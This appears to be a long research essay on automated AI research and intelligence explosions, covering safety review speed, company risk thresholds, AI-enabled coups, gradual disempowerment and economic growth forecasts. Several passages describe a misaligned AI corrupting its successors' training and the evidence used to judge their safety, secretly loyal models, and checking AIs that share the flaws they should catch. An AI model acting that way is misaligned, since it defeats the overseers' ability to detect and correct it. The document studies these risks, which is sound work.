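AI could also make the review faster. If safety work sped up as much as everything else, the review would take nine days and nothing would be lost. But in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord thinks AI would probably speed up the development of new capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond.

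Some evidence supports this. AI is best at work where a computer can check the answer, and in METR's test of open-ended research, the agents did the engineering well but misjudged what was worth publishing. Much safety research requires that sort of judgement. Kinniment and colleagues also report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. But some safety work, such as finding software bugs, is easy to check, and AI may help defenders with it as much as it helps anyone else.

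Some checks also take a fixed amount of time. It may take months of ordinary use to discover how people misuse a model or where it fails. Ord points out that if each release is a much larger jump, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If a company releases a model every six months and progress is ten times as fast, each model is ahead of the last by what used to be five years of progress. Releasing more often would make the jumps smaller, but each model would be in use for less time before the next replaced it.

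Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. But if finding the causes takes a year and a company's rate of progress has doubled, it will have made as much progress as it previously made in two years by the time it understands them.

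### Flaws that pass to successors

AI models already help to shape the models that replace them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants said that developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade answers. One employee of a leading company had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

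A flaw can spread through this work unintentionally. If a model that grades answers gives higher scores to those that sound confident, the next model will learn to sound confident. Ord's more serious worry is that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers AI systems inside major AI companies that could manipulate both how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

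A faster self-improvement loop creates more opportunities for a serious flaw to go undetected. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that every check misses. The chance of at least one such flaw in a year is just under 10% with two generations a year and about 40% with ten.

More generations also bring more chances to catch an inherited flaw. If each round of checks had an independent 50% chance of finding it, only one flaw in 32 would survive five rounds. But that figure depends on the rounds being independent, and if the AI that does the checking has inherited the same flaw, five rounds may be no better than one. All of these probabilities are invented, and there are no good estimates of the real ones.

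This danger therefore depends on how much of the work, especially the checking, people hand over to AI, as well as on how fast the loop runs. It could arise even at a company whose progress was slowing. Speed makes it worse because people under pressure hand over more. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to leave people with fewer results they can read and less time to read them, while competition pushes companies to automate as quickly as they can.

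### When a small lead becomes a commanding one

A three-month lead can grow in two ways. If a rival follows the same path, it stays three months behind, but the gap in capability is whatever the leader achieved in those three months. If only the leader has automated its research, the gap also widens from month to month.

| Pace of the leader | Gap when the rival follows the same path three months later | Gap after one year if only the leader speeds up |
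|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 15 months |
| Ten times as fast | 2½ years | 9¼ years |

The gaps are measured in months and years of progress at the old pace. In the middle column, the lead doesn't last, because Ord expects any intelligence explosion to level off eventually, and three months after the leader levels off, the rival will have caught up. The leader would have to use its temporary superiority to gain something permanent, for example by disabling the rival's computers. In the last column, the rival falls further behind every month, so it matters a great deal whether the methods of automated research leak.

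Even nine years of progress in AI would not give the leading company a decisive strategic advantage if it could use that progress only internally. Some participants at the CSET workshop thought it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to need costly new data and a lot of trial and error in each new field. If the second group is right, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind automation inside them, and governments could respond in the meantime. An AI that could learn a new job from very little data, and test its ideas in simulation, would shorten that lag. The lag is probably shortest for cyberattacks, which need no factories or laboratories.

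Theft would also end a lead, since a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers be able to protect their models even from the most capable states. A company that could do this would reduce the danger of theft while making its own lead last longer.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that even the prospect of a decisive lead in AI could provoke international conflict. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy in a year has a reason to act now, by sabotage or by force, even if that expectation is mistaken.

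### Seizing power with AI labour

A developer with a large lead might be an organisation with a board, thousands of employees and a government watching it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered what would happen if a few people inside such an organisation, or inside a government, used its AI to take power. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers to obey, officials to keep the state running and other people not to intervene, and any of them could refuse. AI systems that can do the work of the soldiers and officials would remove a check that has protected many countries.

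Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build secret loyalties into its models, so that systems an army or ministry buys in good faith later serve someone else. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

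Exclusive access depends most on the speed of the loop. Chan and colleagues note that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. If a handful of executives directed that workforce for six months before anyone else had a comparable one, they would have more skilled labour than most governments. If the loop ran more slowly, rival companies and public agencies would have comparable systems by the time anyone could misuse them.

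A secret loyalty is one of the flaws that an AI model could pass on. A model that secretly favours one person could build the same loyalty into its successors. As AI does more of the research, this becomes easier to hide, because fewer people see how the company trains each model.

The risk from obedient AI soldiers does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A government could introduce such soldiers gradually, over decades, using systems that never improved themselves. Openness also helps least against this risk, because the public might know all about the machines and still be unable to resist them.

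Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI can automate research make a strong case that no employee, including the CEO, could use it to cause a catastrophe. This would require controls on internal tools, which often have fewer restrictions than the products customers use. Chan and colleagues also want AI systems to follow the law, and they want citizens, civil society and the branches of government to be able to detect and contest unlawful uses. An AI that refused illegal orders would restore part of the protection that soldiers used to provide by disobeying them, as long as the people giving the orders could not retrain it.

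### What the companies treat as a warning sign

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic regards AI research as dangerously automated in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

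Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace as two years of progress in one. The baseline is the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers found the earlier wording unclear.

The second case matters because progress could become very fast while people still do part of the work. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility in its argument that the danger was very low.

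OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have similar thresholds. The table gives both companies' 2025 versions.

| Company | Partial automation | Full automation or extreme speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | AI can replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
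| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

These thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's lower threshold concerns labour, and a company would cross it long before its overall progress doubled. Cotra estimates that researchers at Anthropic had to become about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. OpenAI's upper threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, so a three-month review would cover fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. Google DeepMind's term "substantially" leaves room for judgement, though an earlier version of its framework gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example.

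METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had. It based this judgement on the overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build, according to the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going.

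Crossing the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors continued. It now plans to log all critical work on AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test the models' goals, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. Its policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, such as security against the most capable states, but the company says it cannot promise to follow these alone.

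So the threshold provides a warning but doesn't require the company to slow down. It is still useful, because it makes the company say publicly, before any particular model is dangerous, that its research has changed. But the company itself decides when it has crossed the threshold, and estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on the method used.

### The pioneers' warning, and why proof may come late

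The paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, published on September 28, 2026, gave the Singularity argument unusually prominent support. Its authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto), along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They reported that AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier.

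According to Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the paper calculates that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that the ratio of λ to β stays near central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, but Ho and Whitfill found that such estimates are very uncertain. Olson reports that the paper describes an explosion as far from certain and lists things that could prevent it, including shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

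They argue for acting now because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." They recommend placing auditors inside the leading companies, requiring reports on how much research AI does, and building the means to slow or shut down dangerous experiments. They also suggest limiting how fast capabilities grow, one of the restrictions Ord lists. Such a limit needs a measurement that companies and regulators both accept. Given the present uncertainty, a regulator enforcing a limit of twice the old pace could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking it.

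Waiting for clearer evidence may not help. The AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters at the CSET workshop split roughly into those who expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and those who expected progress to level off sooner. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence for the other's view. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, the second camp saw a sign of limited intelligence, while the first blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, the first camp thought the loop was getting stronger, while the second thought AI was finishing the easy tasks and would soon stop making progress. The report concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

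Tests of AI have a related weakness. Toner and colleagues rank research skills from software engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting the direction of a research programme. At the time, they knew of no tests for the top two skills. Full automation of research requires both, so the most informative test results might come only shortly before full automation.

METR's assessment, made more than a year after the workshop, showed that outsiders with enough access can detect that progress has sped up. They still cannot tell whether it will keep speeding up, which is what the two camps disagree about. Their access depends on the company's consent. Toner and colleagues warned that a huge acceleration could take place in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

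### Dangers that need no feedback loop

Cyberattacks show how much harm AI can do without improving itself. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many attackers used cheap, freely available models. Their methods weren't new, and good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers needed a tool that was good enough and easy to get, and they would have had one even if progress at the leading companies had stopped months earlier.

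Anthropic does not count cyberattacks among the main threats in its August risk report because they may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understood this reason but found the omission odd.

The danger of biological weapons also depends on a fixed level of ability. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use existing types of weapon. Another covers AI that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new type. Benzinga reports that the company already acts as though its models could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. As running a given model gets cheaper, more people will have access to this ability each year.

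A fast loop would still make these dangers harder to manage. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that automated research could bring forward the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and could outpace the development of safeguards. If AI would take three years at the old pace to get from helping amateurs to replacing specialists, it would take less than four months at ten times that pace. Governments could do little in that time to stockpile vaccines or screen orders for dangerous DNA.

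The gradual loss of human influence is the clearest case of a catastrophe without a sudden jump in capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the people who run institutions have less reason to consider everyone else's interests. This could happen even if each replacement looks sensible and no AI has hostile goals or exceptional intelligence. The changes can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to get laws passed that make replacing workers easier.

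People might notice and object while they still have votes and property, and a slow process leaves much more time for correction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI would permanently disempower people only if they also lost every realistic way of taking the decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues explain why this could happen but have no measure of how close it is. But a company or government may never pass a threshold that signals it should stop. Doubled progress is a poor warning sign here, because the danger could grow even while AI research stood still.

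### How the framing can mislead

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step between faster AI research and catastrophe needs its own evidence, but people often skip these steps. Suppose that a disaster requires five things: AI research speeds up greatly, the resulting systems are dangerous, they gain access to something important, people fail to intervene, and the damage is beyond recovery. If each has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. Strong evidence for the first raises this to only about 6%.

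The reply is that speed affects the later steps too. If a fast loop left people so little time that each of the other four steps had an 80% chance, the total would rise from 6% to about 41%. This is a good reason to treat speed as more than just one risk factor among many. But the reply needs evidence that speed affects each step. A company with too little time to review a model may still be able to cut off the model's internet access.

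Attention to a single future event can also crowd out dangers that are already here or that have no date. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and they treat AI takeover as just one of many resulting challenges. Anthropic similarly says that one reason to watch AI research is that it could speed up every other threat. Considering these wider effects keeps weapons and cyberattacks in view, but it helps less with gradual disempowerment, where the problem is how many roles people give up, however long that takes.

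The idea of a decisive lead may encourage a race. A company that believes the winner takes everything has a strong reason to cut its safety review short, and so do its rivals once they know what it believes. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because of competition, which shows how strong this pressure can be even on a developer that worries about the outcome. Ignoring the possibility of a decisive lead would not remove the incentive, since companies also race for ordinary profits. Chan and colleagues propose international agreements to slow progress if necessary, with verification methods prepared in advance, so that nobody falls behind by being careful. The main difficulty is verifying research done on ordinary computers inside private companies.

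One response to uncertainty about the next few years is to prepare for several outcomes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper in which the research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open. It recommends better information about who has how much computing power, tools for verifying agreements, and emergency plans, most of which would be useful against cyberattacks even if no intelligence explosion happened. Some of the options may conflict. RAND also wants to secure an American advantage, and the more a government invests in staying ahead, the harder it will be to persuade its rivals to slow down.

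## Why economic change may come from wide use and not from self-improvement

The last claim of the Singularity argument is that the important changes in the world begin with a jump in AI capability. The history of electric power gives a reason to doubt this. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt the factories around the motors.

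In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's paper. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and took roughly twenty more years to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often kept the shafts and belts and drove them with a large electric motor. This saved some energy but changed little about how the work was done. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one part of the plant without stopping the rest. In the 1920s, productivity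 growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher than in the decade before. David linked about half of that rise to the spread of these motors.

Much of the delay made sense at the time, because tearing down an old factory that still ran well was rarely profitable. The new layout therefore spread mainly through new plants in growing industries. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared this history with that of the computer, which had also improved quickly while measured productivity fell short of economists' expectations. But his evidence on motors is a correlation in one country. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity's military effects, also notes that Ristuccia and Solomou have questioned how much electrification raised productivity.

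### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. The AI examples come from software development, where adoption has been unusually quick.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software development |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The principles of electromagnetism | Better language models |
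| Products | Motors and appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | A big motor in place of the steam engine | Programmers learn how to work with agents |
| Adaptation | Factories rebuilt around small motors | Perhaps software made to order for each team |

Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is the slowest because it requires new organisations, training and laws. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that factories needed 40 years to adapt to electricity. He expected adapting to AI to take decades too, and thought it had not really started even in software.

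They compare AI to electricity and the industrial revolution, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. Their forecast of slow effects doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

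People who hold back from using AI may also have good reasons. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. A company can hand those tasks over if they are always the same ones, but if the agent fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, improved by only five or ten percentage points.

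Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. Their original essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the 2025 guide they explained that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They thought researchers were nowhere close to RSI, but conceded in a footnote that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan described RSI as achievable in the lab. He said their framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, perhaps from RSI, made future effects look very different from past ones.

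He still denied that any milestone inside a company would suddenly put everyone out of work. A new medicine, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly an AI designs it. He also thought that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving, as people gradually removed the barriers to using them.

This last point is persuasive, and it shows that large economic changes don't require an intelligence explosion. The forecast that these changes will take decades is weaker, because it rests on past technologies, none of which could help reorganise the workplaces that adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so better models alone can't refute the forecast. Evidence against it would have to come from organisations changing how they work within a few years.

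### Growth from ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect AI to change the economy mainly through wide use, but they expect much faster growth. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, or faster. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, one of them added that AI would in the long run match or surpass people at virtually everything.

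Erdil and Barnett use figures on where American growth has come from to argue against the belief that AI will matter mainly because it speeds up research and development (R&D). Heads of AI companies often express this belief. Altman, for instance, wrote that AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else".

Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute only about 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded R&D. Publicly funded R&D contributed about as much again, so all R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, meaning workers had more equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

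Ordinary labour is also a far larger part of the economy than research. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. A company that wants the most value from AI would therefore usually use it for ordinary work. It would also keep more of the profit, because many of the benefits of research go to other companies.

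These figures probably understate the importance of research. Companies buy more equipment partly because research has made it better, and without such progress each extra machine would eventually add very little output. R&D accounts for about half of the productivity growth that extra equipment does not explain. If all the growth in equipment per worker is attributed to that productivity growth too, R&D's share rises from a fifth to about half.

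The comparison also depends on how much AI multiplies each kind of work. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, doubling the economy's labour would raise output by about 52%, and R&D would have to increase 32-fold to have the same effect. They also mention a higher estimate, based on work by Bloom and colleagues, in which 1% more R&D raises output by 0.3%, so a fourfold increase would be enough. Since AI companies can copy digital researchers quickly, AI might multiply research effort by these amounts well before it doubled the whole workforce.

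Erdil and Barnett think AI is unlikely to automate research first, because research requires more than reasoning. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Of the five most important, it was enough for one. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so they expect large waves of automation in ordinary work before AI takes over research.

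That argument is strong for medicine, but AI research doesn't require tissue samples. In August 2026, AI was already completing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, long before it did a similar share of the work in most other industries. The order that Erdil and Barnett expected looks doubtful, at least for AI research.

Erdil and Barnett also argued that research on AI could not speed itself up for long. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7. If σ were the same for researchers and computing power, and the two had equal weight, even unlimited researchers could raise effective research only about fivefold without more computing power. But Erdil and Barnett had no good estimate of σ for AI research and allowed that it might be 1 or more, which would remove the limit. They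 added that automating parts of research had not yet led to a dramatic acceleration, but METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled weakens that point.

They did not expect all the changes they forecast to happen soon. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Erdil why AI would need another 30 years to do everything that people can do remotely. Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu gave a forecast about five years shorter.

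### Acemoglu's much smaller forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu also left self-improvement out of his forecast, but he expected small effects from wide use as well. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on each task:

1. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks.
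3. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The method is reasonable for a fixed technology, but the inputs came from early studies of chatbots and coding assistants. AI agents that can work alone for many hours have since widened the range of tasks AI can do and raised the possible savings. The forecast is now useful mainly as a record of what a careful economist expected from the AI of that time.

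Erdil and Barnett expect AI eventually to do almost all work, so they reach a very different answer from Acemoglu, and it is misleading to group them with him as sceptics. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that most economists who study AI's effects do not consider recursive self-improvement, while most work on explosive growth ignores the practical constraints of running an AI company.

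### The limit set by the remaining tasks

Even extremely capable AI may add little to output if it does only part of the work. Suppose a company needs 100 hours of labour to make 100 units, and AI takes over 20% of that labour at no cost. Each unit now needs 48 minutes of human work instead of an hour, so the company can make 125 units if it puts the freed hours into the remaining tasks. A much more capable AI that did the same 20% of the work would not increase output any further.

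The limit is this low because the example assumes that each unit of output requires every task in fixed proportions. The limit is higher if companies and customers can partly replace slow, expensive tasks with ones AI has made cheap. The table shows the highest possible output, compared with a starting level of 1, if people move to the work AI can't do.

| Share of labour that AI takes over | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
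|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| One-third | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

There is no limit when σ is 1 or above, because people can always replace more of the slow work. Charles Jones, whose equation underlies much of the work on AI research, calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". As automation makes a task cheaper, its share of total spending falls and the weak links' share rises.

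Narayanan divides programming into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the company can take responsibility for. Writing the code was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, programmers could produce at most 50% more. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing, because people ask for more software when code is cheaper to produce, and somebody then has to specify, test and maintain it.

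A gain at the 25% limit, spread over ten years, would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, more than the average annual growth in American output per hour between 1988 and 2022. So a decade of unusually fast growth could come from AI doing a fifth of existing work, with no acceleration in AI research. But output would rise only if the freed workers found other useful work.

The same arithmetic is also a reason to expect growth to accelerate later. When AI goes from doing 20% of the work to 30%, the limit in the fixed-proportions case rises from 1.25 to 1.43. When it goes from 80% to 90%, the limit doubles, from 5 to 10. Weak links can therefore keep growth modest for a long time, then let it rise sharply as the last of them disappear. Each limit applies to a given share of the work, and a smarter AI may be able to do a larger share.

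### Narrow and broad capabilities

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI needs only the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms to improve itself. Most of the economy needs broad capabilities, and progress in AI research may contribute less and less to those.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its percentage growth rate by 15%, but also shrinks the improvement in broad capabilities from a 1% efficiency gain by 19%, perhaps because those capabilities depend on data that companies cannot easily collect. With each doubling, the growth rate of broad capabilities is then multiplied by 1.15 × 0.81, or about 0.93, so it falls by about 7% even though AI research keeps speeding up. In general, according to Cunningham and colleagues, broad capabilities accelerate only if the research loop is strong enough to outweigh any such weakening of the link between efficiency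 and capabilities.

Companies train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that progress on such tasks need not carry over to the other abilities that AI research requires. He also reports Patel's opposite forecast, made in November, that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away" and would lead by 2030 to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field.

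Patel's forecast requires a research loop that is fast and also improves the broad capabilities. A single discovery, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, could quickly bring about that improvement, so evidence about today's training methods cannot settle whether it will happen.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might be able to redesign the workplace that uses it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that advanced AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow its own adoption, so that companies would need less staff training and fewer consultants to install it. AI also runs on computers and networks that companies already have, which *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives as one reason people have adopted AI faster than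 they adopted the internet.

Some delays come from rules and conflicting interests rather than a shortage of intelligence. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator, and a company may not want to be liable for an AI's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. An AI could draft a plan for a new system in an afternoon, but people who want different things would still have to agree to it.

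New companies could avoid some of these delays. In David's history, the new factory layout spread mainly through new plants. Similarly, a company that starts with AI has no old way of working to undo. If such companies can take customers from established ones, the economy may change faster than any one organisation does. Taking customers is much easier in software or advertising than in hospitals, schools or courts, where newcomers need licences or public money.

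Wide use and self-improvement can also strengthen each other, since revenue from ordinary users pays for chips and research. The six-year singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues also assumes a little automation outside software research. Without that automation, their result doesn't apply, and the chip shortage that Erdil and Barnett expect could still stop AI research from speeding itself up for long. Companies also have to turn the revenue into computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

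Robots could remove the weak links in physical work. Economists' growth models often predict growth of 20% a year or more once machines can do every task, because no human task remains to hold back the rest. Advocates of this view expect very capable AI to work out how to build robots as good as human workers, but people would then have to manufacture them. If the world started with a million such robots and doubled the number every year, matching a human workforce of roughly 3.5 billion would take about twelve years, or about six if the number doubled every six months. Either would be much slower than an intelligence explosion that lasts a few months, but far faster than the spread of electric motors.

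MacAskill and Moorhouse think that faster research could itself bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Slow adoption would not necessarily make the change more gradual. If every invention took exactly twenty years to reach ordinary use, people would see little change for twenty years, and then a century's worth of inventions would arrive within the next ten. The change would be more gradual if organisations could absorb only so much at once, or if most of the inventions were waiting for the same trials, factories or permits.

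The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, questioned whether the dispute matters much in practice. He was agnostic about a runaway loop, but thought AI would look godlike by 2040 with or without one. He may be right about what AI will be able to do, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that its effects on the economy could still come decades later.

### The assumption that divides the sides

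Much of the disagreement is about whether more capable AI also removes the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles are outside the technology, so faster progress in the lab does little to reduce them. Writers who expect fast growth think that sufficiently capable AI would get around most of them by running better experiments, building robots or taking over the work of organising change.

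The same rate of progress in AI research could lead to very different economic growth, depending on whether AI keeps taking over more tasks. Suppose AI does half of all work, every task is necessary, and people move to whatever work is left. If the other half always needs people, automation can double output only once, however capable AI becomes. If each year's progress lets AI take over half of the remaining work, the limit on output doubles every year.

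Erdil and Barnett agree with those who predict fast growth that AI will eventually do almost everything, but they expect companies to remove the weak links one industry at a time, mostly by buying more computing power and putting AI to ordinary work. The public would then see years of disruption before growth becomes explosive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think research could speed up first, which might give the public much less warning.

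These views differ on how much better models will shorten the time that a hospital or an insurance company needs to reorganise its work. If the obstacles are mainly outside the technology, even a much better model should make little difference. If capable AI can remove the obstacles to its own use, that time should fall noticeably with each new generation of models, including in places where rules and old habits have been slowest to change.

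## 2023 to 2026: where changes in work, output and society have come from

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how AI has changed work and output. If the important changes begin with jumps in capability, they should appear soon after much better models do, whereas changes that come mainly from wide use should build up as people and firms adopt existing systems. METR found faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025 onwards, so self-improvement through AI-accelerated research is unlikely to have caused anything that was well under way by then.

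### Who uses AI at work

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of all firms used AI at the end of 2025, so adoption rose by roughly seven percentage points in a year when AI agents improved greatly.

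Many more employees use AI occasionally than daily. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% used it at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and also found adoption widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains, mostly from new products and extra demand rather than cost cuts, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

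As a rough estimate, if the 16% of employees who use AI daily each save 5% of their hours, and nobody else saves any, the economy saves 0.8% of all hours worked (0.16 × 0.05). If people put that time into equally useful work, output rises by about 0.8%, once. The 5% is an assumption and could easily be too low for some jobs. At 17.5%, or seven hours in a 40-hour week, the total would be 2.8%. But 5% could also be too high, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

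### Productivity

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (December 8, 2026). In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. That is a rise of about 1.2% in three months, and the bureau first estimated the annual rate at 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence on its own.

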